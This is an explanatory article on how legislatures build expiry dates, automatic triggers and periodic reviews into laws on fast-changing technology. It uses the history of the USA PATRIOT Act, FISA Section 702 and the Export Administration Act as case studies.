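# Sunset clauses, automatic triggers and periodic review in laws on fast-changing technology

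## Three ways to build change into a law

Lawmakers who expect circumstances to change, as they do with technology, have three common ways to build change into a statute. A sunset clause ends a law, or part of it, on a stated date unless the legislature renews it. An automatic trigger changes what the law requires when a stated event occurs, without a new vote. Periodic review is a duty to examine at set times how a law is working, while the law stays in force. Choosing among them is hardest for a restraint statute, a law by which a country limits its own development or testing of a technology, because foreign governments watch such a law and plan around it.

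Suppose a country bans test flights of fighter aircraft that pick their own targets. Its lawmakers could write the ban in any of these forms:

| Device | Wording | If the legislature does nothing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | "This ban ends on December 31, 2030." | The ban ends on that date. | The legislature sitting in 2030, including any minority able to block renewal |
| Automatic trigger | "This ban ends 30 days after the President certifies that another state has flown such an aircraft." | The ban stays until the certification, then ends. | The lawmakers who chose the event, the foreign state, and the President |
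| Periodic review | "Every three years the Academy of Sciences shall report on whether the ban should continue." | The ban stays. | The legislature of the day, with the report in hand |

The three approaches differ mostly in what happens if the legislature does nothing. Gersen (2007) observes in *Temporary Legislation* that this default is the only difference between temporary and permanent laws. It matters a great deal because passing any law takes so much effort. A ban with periodic review stays in force unless lawmakers act, just as an ordinary permanent ban does. The review report gives them information and an occasion to act, but they can ignore both. Gersen mentions in passing a review duty of this type in American telecommunications law. Since 1998, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has had to review its rules for telecommunications providers in every even-numbered year and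 consider whether competition has made any of them unnecessary.

An automatic trigger divides a decision among several people, who act at different times. The lawmakers who pass the ban choose the event, and a foreign government decides whether to bring it about. Someone must then establish that it has happened. Here the President does so by issuing a certification, a formal statement that a condition in the statute has been met. The invented clause is a rival-conduct trigger, because it depends on what a foreign state does. Other triggers depend on numbers, as in the tax cuts American lawmakers proposed in 2017, which would have shrunk automatically if the economy grew too slowly. Kysar (2019), in *Dynamic Legislation*, separates laws that prompt a legislature to act, such as those with sunset clauses, from laws that adjust themselves, such as income tax brackets that rise with inflation.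 Kysar prefers the self-adjusting kind but concedes that it is often hard to design, because the drafters need to know in advance what to measure. They can use a published index for inflation, but they have no such index for a secret test flight in another country.

### Why laws on technology age

Lawmakers who regulate a technology early know too little about it, but if they wait, it becomes hard to change. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, called this the "dilemma of control" in 1980. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as saying that by the time the harmful consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". For example, a self-targeting fighter aircraft is easy to ban while it exists only as drawings, but nobody can yet say whether it would be dangerous. Ten years later, people know, but the air force has squadrons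 of them and factories depend on the orders.

Collingridge also proposed remedies, which Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, prefer technologies that tolerate error, and favor decisions they can correct later. This advice applies to bans as well, because a legislature that forbids something early is acting on the same poor information as one that permits it.

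Legislatures also seldom revisit laws they have passed. *Delegation and Time* (Adler and Walker, 2020) traces what happens when Congress delegates power to an agency, letting it settle or change the details of a law, and then leaves the statute alone for years. In 2010 the FCC issued its first "open internet" order, on how internet providers may treat traffic, under a 1934 act that Congress had last substantially revised in 1996. That revision came a year before the first Wi-Fi standard, and before Google, Wikipedia or Facebook existed.

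Congress designed the Clean Air Act in 1970 mainly for local air pollution and last overhauled it in 1990. The Senate considered giving the Environmental Protection Agency power over carbon dioxide from cars in that overhaul, but the final text had no express provision on greenhouse gases. From 1999 to 2007 members of Congress introduced more than 200 bills to regulate those gases, and none passed. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that the existing wording covered them, so the agency had to apply an old law to a problem its drafters had left out.

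This leaves the updating to someone other than the legislature, which Adler and Walker see as a loss of democratic control. They record an objection from Joseph Postell, who suggested that an agency may bring an old law closer to what current voters want by rereading it for a new purpose. They reply that favorable opinion polls are no substitute for a vote in Congress.

Congress has put expiry dates on many "authorizations of appropriations", the provisions that set out how much money lawmakers envision for a federal program. Adler and Walker report that 971 of these had expired as of 2019, and that Congress still put more than $300 billion into such programs for that year. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) lists 1,447 expired authorizations and links 512 of them to $494 billion of spending in 2026. In an earlier edition, *Expired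 and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024*, the office estimated that 49 percent had expired at least a decade before, the oldest in 1980. House and Senate rules can block money for a program with an expired authorization, but Congress has often waived them.

These dates are not true sunset clauses, because the agency and its powers continue after the dates pass. The growing number of missed dates is fairly good evidence that a date without consequences does not make lawmakers revisit a law. It is weak evidence of what they do when something they value will end, since here nothing ends.

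### From army budgets to security laws

The US Constitution itself bars Congress from appropriating money for an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit in *Federalist* No. 26, one of the essays that argued for ratification. He argued that legislators would have to debate the need for a standing army at least every two years and vote on it "in the face of their constituents", and that each vote would give the opposition a chance to raise the alarm. Gersen finds this plausible but far from certain. Lawmakers may pass a temporary law more readily than a permanent one and examine each renewal less closely, so a bad policy could last just as long through repeated renewals.

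The first Congress had a similar argument in 1789 over import duties. Some members thought an expiry date unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that without a date, the president or a single house could block the repeal. Congress adopted James Madison's proposal to include an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson went much further that year, writing to Madison that every law and constitution naturally expires after 19 years because no generation may bind the next. Madison thought such expiry would cause instability and factional struggle.

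The name "sunset" caught on in the 1970s. The Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a citizens' group frustrated in its attempts to reform the state's regulators, popularized the idea, and in 1976 Colorado passed the first state sunset law. *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002), a report by Congress's research service, describes the usual design, which combines two of the devices. An agency ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and a systematic evaluation takes place before that date. By 1982, 36 states had such laws, but 12 of them had stopped using them by 1990. The reviews took too much time and money, interest groups lobbied hard, and fewer agencies closed than supporters had hoped.

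Texas did better than most. It abolished 44 agencies and consolidated 11 between 1978 and 2001, and its sunset commission estimated its own return at $42.50 for every dollar spent. In 1993 the state nearly abolished the commission. The U.S. Senate voted 87 to 1 in 1978 for a bill requiring Congress to review nearly all federal programs at least once every ten years, but it never became law.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress put expiry dates on some of the new surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, an antiterrorism law. When the dates arrived in late 2005, lawmakers extended the powers for three months, then renewed most of them in March 2006. Gersen argues that expiry dates suit laws on newly recognized risks because lawmakers learn more before the law expires. Kysar (2011) disputes this.

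Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2014), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, treat a temporary law as an experiment. They imagine a two-year smoking ban in a city where 95 percent of restaurants allow smoking. If nearly all of them go back to smoking afterward, the old pattern was what owners and customers wanted. If only 10 percent do, the city had been stuck in a pattern that no owner could profitably abandon alone, and the ban doesn't need to be renewed. Lawmakers would learn less from a temporary restraint on a dangerous technology. If ten years pass under a ban without incident, the ban may have worked or may not have been needed, and letting it expire to find out could be dangerous.

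### Why a promise to hold back may not last

Expiry dates help a country correct its mistakes, but they do little for people who have to rely on the law. Economists call the problem these people face time inconsistency. A policy is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but no longer the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. The government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams. If people believed this, they would stay away. But once houses stand on the plain, the best remaining policy is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams, even though nobody has been shortsighted or dishonest.

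The paper's two-period model shows where the trouble enters. Call the government's policies p₁ and p₂, the citizens' choices x₁ and x₂, and the welfare of society S. Citizens look ahead, so their first choice x₁ depends partly on what they expect p₂ to be. When period 2 comes, x₁ is already in the past, and a government choosing the best p₂ for the moment leaves out this term:

(∂x₁/∂p₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

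The first factor is how much the expected later policy changed the earlier choice. The second is how much that choice affected society, both directly and through what citizens did next. If either factor is zero, the best plan and the best later decision don't conflict. If neither is zero, the government does worse by choosing afresh each time than by following a suitable rule. Kydland and Prescott point out that nothing makes later policymakers consider how expectations of their policy affected earlier decisions.

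Their model concerns a government and its own citizens, whereas a rival state has aims of its own. The reasoning still applies because the rival also has to act now on a guess about later policy. A government may gain by promising to hold back a technology if the promise persuades a rival to hold back too. Once the rival has disbanded its teams, the same government may gain by starting again. A rival that expects this keeps its teams. The promise lacks credibility, which is the degree to which others expect a government to keep a commitment even when it would gain by breaking it.

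Kydland and Prescott's remedy is a rule that constrains later policymakers. An automatic trigger is such a rule, and its effect depends on later events. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule may prescribe different responses to different circumstances, so long as it fixes them in advance.

### Why repeal does not settle the matter

When a country adopts a restraint, its rivals want it to last, but the country itself wants to be able to correct it. A country that limited its own AI development by statute would face both demands.

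A legislature can repeal any law an earlier one passed, but repeal can be difficult. The power to repeal therefore doesn't guarantee that a country will correct its mistakes, or make it foolish for a rival to rely on the country's statutes. In the United States, a bill has to pass the House and the Senate and then win either the president's signature or the two-thirds vote in both chambers needed to override a veto. In the Senate, 41 of the 100 senators can usually stop it by refusing to end debate. Political scientists call these places where a bill can die veto points. Kysar cites an estimate by the political scientist Sarah Binder that by 2014 Congress was deadlocked on about three-quarters of significant issues, compared with 27 percent at the low point in the 1960s.

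Suppose 45 senators want to keep the aircraft ban and 55 want to end it. If the ban is permanent, the 45 can block repeal. If it has a sunset clause, they cannot renew it and it lapses. A ban with a sunset clause can lapse even if 55 senators support it, because the other 45 can block renewal. Protecting a permanent ban from repeal takes only 41 senators, while renewing an expiring one takes 60, as well as the House and usually the president. Adler and Walker describe this as moving the burden of inertia from those who want repeal to those who want reauthorization, the passage of a new act that extends the law. They add that legislators may be more willing to pass a law they expect to be short-lived, so for some restraints the choice may be between an expiring ban and no ban.

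A permanent ban therefore gives a rival more to rely on, but the country may be stuck with a mistake that most of its legislators can see. A sunset clause makes the mistake easy to correct, but the rival also knows when the ban may end. An automatic trigger could avoid both problems by keeping the ban in place through shifting majorities until a specified event occurs, then ending it without a vote. But lawmakers have to choose that event when they write the law, which is when they know least, on Collingridge's account.

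## The USA PATRIOT Act and Section 702

Congress put expiry dates on many of the surveillance provisions it passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The first group came mainly from the USA PATRIOT Act. Congress made most of those provisions permanent in 2006, but three others lapsed in March 2020. Section 702, a separate power from 2008 to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, lapsed on June 12, 2026. Congress lets hundreds of budget authorizations expire because little happens when they do, but agencies stood to lose powers when these provisions expired, and lawmakers fought over the dates for two decades. The comparison with a law that restrains the government is imperfect, because the government regains a permission when such a law lapses instead of losing one.

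The longest fights were over powers in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). The act lets the government wiretap suspected spies and terrorists inside the United States with orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret. The government generally has to show the court probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one.

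### Which powers had a date

Section 224 of the PATRIOT Act set 16 provisions in the act's surveillance title to expire on December 31, 2005. The rest of that title was permanent from the start, including the provision on "sneak and peek" warrants, which let agents search a place and tell its owner later. In 2004 Congress gave one more power the same expiry date.

Three of the 17 provisions matter most for what followed. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) traces their history. Section 215 let the government get a court order for "any tangible thing" relevant to an intelligence or terrorism investigation. Before 2001, investigators could demand records from only four kinds of business (common carriers, lodgings, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms), and they needed specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a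 foreign power or its agent. Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a target who changes phones. The "lone wolf" provision, added in 2004, covered foreigners engaged in international terrorism whom investigators could not link to any foreign power or group.

The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* (2006) examined what would have happened to each provision on the expiry date. Where an expiring section had replaced older law, the older law would have returned automatically unless Congress had changed it in the meantime. Later amendments to an expiring section would have expired with it. In 2002, for instance, Congress implemented a treaty by adding two crimes, bombing public places and financing terrorism, to the list of offenses that justify a wiretap. It put them in a paragraph that the PATRIOT Act had created and that was due to expire. The report found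 no other sign that Congress meant these additions to be temporary.

Some of the expiring provisions also limited the government. Section 223, for example, dealt with civil liability and discipline for officials who violated people's privacy. Because Congress had set the same expiry date for many provisions, a lapse would have removed this safeguard along with the powers it limited.

Section 224 also contained a savings clause, a provision that lets orders or investigations begun under a law continue after the law ends. The expiring powers would remain available in any foreign intelligence investigation that had begun before the expiration date, and for any "offense or potential offense" that had begun or occurred before it. If the FBI had opened an investigation of a suspected spy on December 30, 2005, and the powers had ended the next day, agents could have kept using roving wiretaps in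 that investigation for as long as it lasted, possibly years. They would have had to use the older law for a spy they first noticed in January.

The Congressional Research Service found the phrase "potential offense" unclear. It could mean conduct before the sunset date that investigators only later recognize as a crime, or a crime after that date that grows out of earlier preparations. The first reading seemed more likely to the analysts, but they called the point debatable. Under the second, agents could use the expired powers to investigate crimes committed well after the sunset date.

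### Ten deadlines

Congress did not let the original sunset date take effect. It faced ten deadlines for these powers between 2005 and 2020, counting each new date it set.

| Expiry date | What Congress did | What changed besides the date |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2005 | Moved the date to February 3, 2006 | Nothing |
| February 3, 2006 | Moved the date to March 10, 2006 | Nothing |
| March 10, 2006 | Made 14 provisions permanent and moved the date for the other three to December 31, 2009 | Tighter rules for section 215 |
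| December 31, 2009 | Moved the date to February 28, 2010 | Nothing |
| February 28, 2010 | Moved the date to February 28, 2011 | Nothing |
| February 28, 2011 | Moved the date to May 27, 2011 | Nothing |
| May 27, 2011 | Moved the date to June 1, 2015 | Nothing |
| June 1, 2015 | Let the powers lapse, then renewed them a day later until December 15, 2019 | New limits on collecting telephone records |
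| December 15, 2019 | Moved the date to March 15, 2020 | Nothing |
| March 15, 2020 | Let the powers lapse | The older law returned for new investigations |

The debate before the first deadline came closest to the kind that supporters of expiry dates hope for. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks had said that "a full and informed debate on the Patriot Act would be healthy." In 2004 the Justice Department published a report on how it had used the act. An official later testified that agents had used section 201, which allowed wiretaps for more terrorism crimes, four times in two cases, and section 202, which allowed them for computer fraud, twice. One of the section 201 cases concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader who had tried to buy hand grenades to bomb abortion clinics.

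The Congressional Research Service noted that a critic could question whether the government needed the new power in that case, because explosives offenses were already on the permanent list of crimes that justify a wiretap. Six uses, some of which may not have depended on the provision, are little evidence that it was needed. Congress nonetheless made both sections permanent in March 2006.

Congress was more careful with section 215 in the 2006 law. Previously, an application only had to specify that the government wanted the records for a suitable investigation, but now it had to include a statement of facts showing reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant. The law also let only three senior FBI officials approve requests for especially sensitive records, such as those on library loans, gun sales, tax returns and medical treatment. Librarians had objected so strongly to section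 215 that people called it the "library provision". The new relevance test was still fairly easy to pass, because the law presumed that records were relevant if they were about a suspected foreign agent or anyone in contact with one under investigation.

Over the next five years Congress only moved the dates. The first of these four extensions was a section in a military spending act.

In the summer of 2013, news organizations began reporting on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency had been using section 215 to collect telephone metadata in bulk, meaning records of calls but not what people said in them. According to Liu, the controversy over section 215 complicated the renewal of all three powers, and they expired on June 1, 2015. The next day, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which renewed them for four and a half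 years. The act also required the government to request telephone records by a specific term, such as a phone number or a person's name, instead of collecting everyone's.

This is the clearest reform in the series, and the deadline helped. Supporters of the three powers needed a new act to keep them, so opponents of bulk collection didn't have to assemble a majority to repeal a permanent law. But the same powers had come up for renewal four times between 2009 and 2011 without any reform. The difference in 2015 was that the public had learned from a leak what the government was doing.

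Congress missed the last deadline, and the powers expired on March 15, 2020, just as the COVID-19 pandemic was reaching the United States. The Senate passed a 77-day extension the next day, according to FPRI's *The FBI's FISA Process Is Broken* (2020). In May it passed a longer renewal with some reforms and sent it back to the House (Klitenic and Serafino, *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27*, 2020). A year after the lapse, Congress still hadn't enacted a renewal. The FBI could go on using the powers in investigations that had begun before the lapse. In new investigations it could no longer demand "any tangible thing" and could seek records only from the four kinds of business on an older list.

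### A yearly approval in place of individual warrants

Section 702 works on a much larger scale. Congress created it in 2008 to replace a temporary law passed the year before. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, sent the surveillance court procedures for choosing targets, handling information about Americans, and searching what the agencies had collected. If the court approved, the agencies could choose targets for up to a year without a court ruling on each one, provided they reasonably believed the targets were foreigners outside the United States. They could then direct American communications companies to hand over those people's messages.

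The government estimates it had 349,823 such targets in 2025, according to figures collected in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). It also says more than 60 percent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on this collection. When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies get the American's messages too. The FBI can search the collection for an American's name or email address without a warrant. Most of the argument in Congress is about these searches.

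Congress extended section 702 for five years in 2012 without changing it. In January 2018 it renewed the power until the end of 2023 and required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of searches about Americans in certain criminal investigations. Congress then briefly extended the power into April 2024. That month it renewed the power for two years and wrote into law the FBI's internal procedures for approving searches about Americans.

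The FBI reported 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The prospect of a difficult renewal may have encouraged the FBI to search less, but the figures can't show how much of the drop was due to the expiry date, because the 2024 law partly codified procedures the FBI had already adopted.

### How the power lapsed

The two-year renewal ran out in April 2026. Congress passed short extensions, the last to June 12, in the hope of reaching an agreement. Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called this "kicking the ball down the road" in *The 702 Ultimatum* (2026). The group wanted a warrant requirement for searches about Americans and preferred to let Section 702 lapse rather than renew it without one.

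The Senate bill would have required twice-yearly inspector general reviews and an FBI attorney's approval for searches about Americans, according to a statement from the Senate Republican Leader, *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026). These changes are modest next to a warrant requirement, but they suggest that the deadline led to some bargaining over how the power should work.

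The argument then shifted to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats objected, including several who had long supported section 702. A procedural vote in the Senate failed on June 5, with seven Republicans joining Democrats, as CBS News reported in *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On June 11 the House rejected a short extension by 198 to 218, with seven Democrats in favor and 19 Republicans against. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) quotes Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, saying that negotiations could resume only if Trump reversed his choice of Pulte.

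Privacy concerns also contributed to the lapse. Thomas Massie, one of the Republicans who voted no, cited the lack of a warrant requirement. *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), a fact sheet from the privacy group EPIC, includes among its "myths" the claim that Pulte's appointment alone caused the lapse. EPIC has an interest in that conclusion, but the Republican no votes partly support it. After the lapse, Trump said he wouldn't sign a renewal unless Congress tied it to a bill requiring proof of citizenship from voters, according to Fox News' *Dem senators line up behind FISA renewal despite differing concerns* (2026).

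### Nine more months of collection

The lapse did not stop the collection. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that, under a savings clause in the 2008 law, any "order, authorization, or directive" issued under section 702 stays in effect until it expires. The surveillance court had approved the program for another year in March 2026. A letter from two senators, which congress.wiki (2026) reproduces from the Congressional Record, dates the court's order March 17. The approval therefore lasts until March 17, 2027, about nine months after the law lapsed.

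This extra period could have lasted anywhere from one day to almost a year, depending on when the court had last given its yearly approval. An agency that expects the law to expire therefore has a reason to seek that approval shortly before the expiry date. Whatever the motive in this case, the court gave its approval about a month before the original April deadline. The extensions that Congress passed in April did not lengthen the period the court had approved.

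Lawmakers disagreed about whether the arrangement would hold. Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, worried that companies would lose their protection from lawsuits and might stop cooperating. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, said that reliance on the court's yearly approval had "never been tested in court".

Both concerns look overstated. Under the savings clause, the liability protections continue to apply to any directive still in effect. The surveillance court can also order a company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses. Courts have not yet ruled on section 702's own clause, but the Congressional Research Service found a close precedent from 2008. The temporary law that preceded section 702 had expired with a similar clause, and the government asked the surveillance court to enforce a directive against a company that was resisting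 it. The court held that it still had jurisdiction and that the directive remained in force. An appeals court upheld the result without addressing jurisdiction. McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that advocates on all sides expected any challenge by companies to fail.

Once the approval runs out, the government will generally have to go back to seeking an individual order for each target, which requires the Attorney General's approval, a sworn statement of facts and a court's finding of probable cause. It can hardly do this for 350,000 people, and many of them probably don't meet that standard, since section 702 does not require a target to be an agent of a foreign power. A separate provision lets the President authorize some surveillance without a court order, but mainly of channels that only foreign powers use.

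On June 6, a week before the lapse, two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They urged him to have the intelligence agencies list the targets they might lose, find other ways to watch them and, "if necessary", draft an executive order to fill the gap. Presidents had kept export controls going in a similar way, using emergency powers after the underlying statute expired.

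The savings clause also moved the real deadline into the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and the new members take their seats in January. Supporters of section 702 wanted to renew it before then, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching a renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Himes as warning that "a very different 702" would emerge in the first quarter of 2027. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). More than 25 civil society groups opposed using the defense bill, arguing that it would prevent a proper debate.

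Congress had not renewed section 702 by December 4, 2026, nearly six months after the lapse, and collection was continuing under the March approval.

### What lawmakers learned, and from whom

Scholars of temporary law disagree about the value of expiry dates. Gersen values them because they spread power over time, giving a later legislature its own say, and because lawmakers learn from them. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, replies that expiry yields little information and invites lobbying. For example, a company whose tax break ends every two years has a reason to court lawmakers each time, and they have a reason to keep it waiting.

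The record mostly supports Kysar's view on information. The first deadline produced useful figures on wiretaps, but Congress made the provisions permanent based on evidence of six uses. It then extended section 215 four times before the public learned that the government was using it to collect telephone records in bulk. This was the most important fact about how the section was being used, and the expiry dates did not help voters judge the program while it remained secret.

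Something similar happened in 2026. On April 30, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish the surveillance court's March opinion within 15 days, so that it could inform the debate on renewal. Members of Congress had received a classified copy, but the public still had no version in early December, months after the June votes. Gersen could fairly answer that lawmakers with access learned something from the opinion, and that under a permanent law nobody would have had a reason to ask for its publication.

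Gersen has the stronger argument about power. The expiry dates gave the opposition regular chances to extract concessions, much as Hamilton expected army budgets to do, and in 2015 it won real ones. But the same leverage works just as well for unrelated purposes. In 2026 Democrats used it to oppose an appointment and Trump used it to push for a voting bill, and neither demand concerned whether section 702 was working.

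These cases provide less evidence about paid lobbying, because the most active petitioners were intelligence officials, who wanted the powers back, and civil liberties groups, who wanted them limited. Kysar's warning probably applies more directly to laws that decide which companies make money, such as a restraint on a valuable technology.

### Why the older law matters

Oh (2015) argues in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* that whether Congress renews a temporary law depends on the permanent law that would apply if it expired. This theory explains the surveillance record better than either of the other two.

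A senator with the deciding vote on section 215 might prefer reform to both a plain extension and a return to the older law, which would follow if the section lapsed. If the senator's second choice is a plain extension, supporters of the existing version can refuse any reform, because the senator will vote to extend it rather than let it lapse. This fits 2009 to 2011. If the senator's second choice is the older law, supporters have to offer a reform or lose the power. The Snowden documents seem to have moved enough lawmakers from the first position to the second by 2015, although the older law was the same as in 2011.

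By 2020 a lapse was even easier to tolerate. The older law allowed some access to business records, and the savings clause protected every investigation already under way. The lapse continued because nobody faced a sudden loss large enough to force an agreement.

Voting against the extension of Section 702 in June carried fairly little risk, because the same collection would continue for nine more months before any return to the older law. This could reconcile the delay with Oh's argument, which seems to predict a quick renewal because the older law would be a terrible substitute from the government's point of view. If Oh is right, the pressure to renew should rise sharply as March 17, 2027, approaches. The push for a vote before the new Congress arrives is consistent with this, although supporters also had a simple partisan reason to hurry.

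Congress changed these surveillance powers only when it renewed them for two years or more, as it did in 2006, 2015, 2018 and 2024. Extensions of a few weeks or months changed nothing, because they were meant to give Congress more time to reach an agreement. The renewals of 2011 and 2012 also left the powers as they were, even though they lasted four and five years.

The answer to Oh's question about which law applies after a sunset is worse for supporters of a ban, because the banned activity usually becomes legal again. That is what the ban's opponents want, and they can get it by preventing a renewal, without winning a vote or offering a compromise. Intelligence agencies pressed for the renewal of surveillance powers at every deadline, whereas the agencies and companies most affected by a ban on their own work would more likely press for it to lapse. A temporary national law that displaces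 state AI laws raises the same question, since the state laws could apply again once it ended.

A savings clause would also have to work differently in a law that restricts an activity. Section 702's clause extended a permission for work already under way. The same wording in a ban on test flights might allow investigations of past violations to continue without preventing a new flight the day after the ban expired. To give other countries any warning, the drafters would have to specify that the ban itself continues for a fixed period after the expiry date.

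## The Export Administration Act

A policy can also continue after its statute expires, even without a savings clause. The Export Administration Act of 1979, which let the president control sales abroad of "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military applications), had an expiry date. Between September 30, 1990, and August 13, 2018, the act was in force for only about 26 months, but five presidents in a row used emergency powers to keep the controls running the whole time.

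Under the act, the Commerce Department kept a list of controlled goods, software and technical knowledge, including powerful computers and machine tools capable of making missile parts. A company needed a license to send a listed item to certain countries. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2010 report *The Export Administration Act*, the department reviewed 21,213 license applications and denied 177 in fiscal year 2008, seven years into the act's longest lapse.

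Export controls had carried expiry dates since just after the Second World War, and at first Congress renewed them on time. The Export Control Act of 1949 was due to end in 1951, but Congress kept renewing it for almost twenty years with few changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). In 1976 a successor to that act lapsed, and President Ford continued the controls under a wartime trade law from 1917. The Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed twice in the 1980s and four more times from 1990 on. Notes in the U.S. Code record the changes to its expiry date.

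| Act expired | President's emergency order | How the lapse ended |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 1990 | September 30, 1990 (George H. W. Bush) | In March 1993 Congress moved the date to June 30, 1994 |
| June 30, 1994 | June 30, 1994 (Clinton) | Days later, Congress moved the date to August 20, 1994 |
| August 20, 1994 | August 19, 1994 (Clinton) | On November 13, 2000, Congress moved the date to August 20, 2001 |
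| August 20, 2001 | August 17, 2001 (George W. Bush) | On August 13, 2018, a permanent law replaced the act |

### An emergency in place of a statute

The orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It lets a president regulate exports and many other dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad.

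The act lapsed for the last time on August 20, 2001. Three days earlier, President Bush had declared an emergency because the expiry would leave the country without an export control law. He ordered the Commerce Department to continue carrying out the act's provisions "to the extent permitted by law" and to keep the regulations in force. Exporters therefore still needed the same licenses from the same officials after the act lapsed.

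An emergency of this kind ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, and from 2002 presidents did so every year. In his 2012 notice, President Obama explained that he was continuing the emergency because Congress had not renewed the act. Unlike a renewal of the act, the notice did not need a vote in Congress.

Courts accepted the practice of treating a missed vote in Congress as a foreign threat, odd as it seems. In *Micei International v. Department of Commerce* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the practice as longstanding and consistent with what Congress expected.

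### What the emergency powers lacked

Until 2007, the maximum criminal fine under the emergency law was $50,000, compared with $250,000 for an individual and $1 million or more for a firm under the lapsed act. Congress then raised the emergency law's maximum criminal penalty to $1 million and 20 years in prison, and its maximum civil penalty to $250,000. After that, individuals faced harsher penalties under the emergency law than under the act it had temporarily replaced.

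The department's enforcement agents also lost their own police powers, such as the power to make arrests and carry firearms. To regain these powers, the agents had to become special deputy U.S. marshals, which took time and money away from investigations. The emergency law also didn't explicitly cover the act's rules against joining foreign boycotts of friendly countries.

Congress was most concerned about the loss of confidentiality. License applications contain details of a company's products and customers, and the 1979 act kept them secret. The Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold records that another statute exempts from disclosure, but the emergency law contained no such exemption. In the late 1990s two Florida newspapers asked for records of licenses to export to Cuba. A federal judge ruled in 2000 that neither an expired statute nor an executive order could protect the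 records.

Congress responded by reviving the act that November, according to *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Commerce* (2013), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. An appeals court then let the department keep the Cuba records secret. In 2003 the D.C. Circuit also sided with the department in a similar case, reasoning that Congress had accepted the emergency arrangement.

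The California judge disagreed ten years later. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had asked about exports of surveillance equipment. The department replied that it had processed 45 applications since 2006, approving 24 and denying none, but refused to release them. The judge held that the department could not rely on the lapsed act, because a president cannot change a statute's expiry date. While the department's appeal was pending, Congress helped it again with a provision in a law on transferring naval vessels. The Ninth Circuit (2015) then set the ruling aside.

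The *Micei* case tested the controls more directly. The department had fined Micei, a Macedonian supplier of sporting and military goods, $126,000 and suspended its export privileges for five years over transactions in 2003. Micei argued that the emergency law gave the department no power to impose such suspensions. *Suit Claims BIS Lacks Legal Power to Impose Denial Orders* (Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, 2009) said the department could lose one of its strongest enforcement tools if that argument succeeded.

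The D.C. Circuit did not decide the merits of Micei's appeal. The clause that sent such appeals directly to it had expired with the act, and the judges held that a president could not revive it. A general savings statute allows punishment under an expired law for violations committed while it was in force, but Micei's alleged violations came two years after the lapse. The judges sent the case to a trial court and added that the emergency law "might very well permit" the president to maintain many of the act's substantive provisions.

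These rulings embarrassed the government but did not free anyone to export. The lawsuits exposed particular gaps in the emergency arrangement, but none of them ended the licensing system.

### Why Congress did not renew the act

Hardly anyone in these debates wanted to abolish export controls. Industry groups wanted looser ones, arguing that foreign buyers would otherwise get the same goods from other countries. Their opponents in Congress feared that American technology would end up in foreign weapons. In *The Export Administration Act*, Fergusson (2003) attributes the difficulty of passing a new law partly to this disagreement.

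The House passed a rewrite in 1996, but the Senate never voted on it. In 1999 a Senate committee approved another by 20 to 0, but several senators with security concerns kept it off the floor. One disputed provision would have eased controls on "mass market" goods, those sold in large volumes, and critics thought it would free many sensitive items from control at once.

Congress came closest to replacing the Act on September 6, 2001, when the Senate passed a new bill by 85 to 14 (Fergusson, Shuey and colleagues, *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization*, 2003). A House committee had already attached 35 amendments to its own version, and another committee added more in March 2002. The Bush administration supported the Senate's bill and opposed the House's changes. The full House never voted on the legislation.

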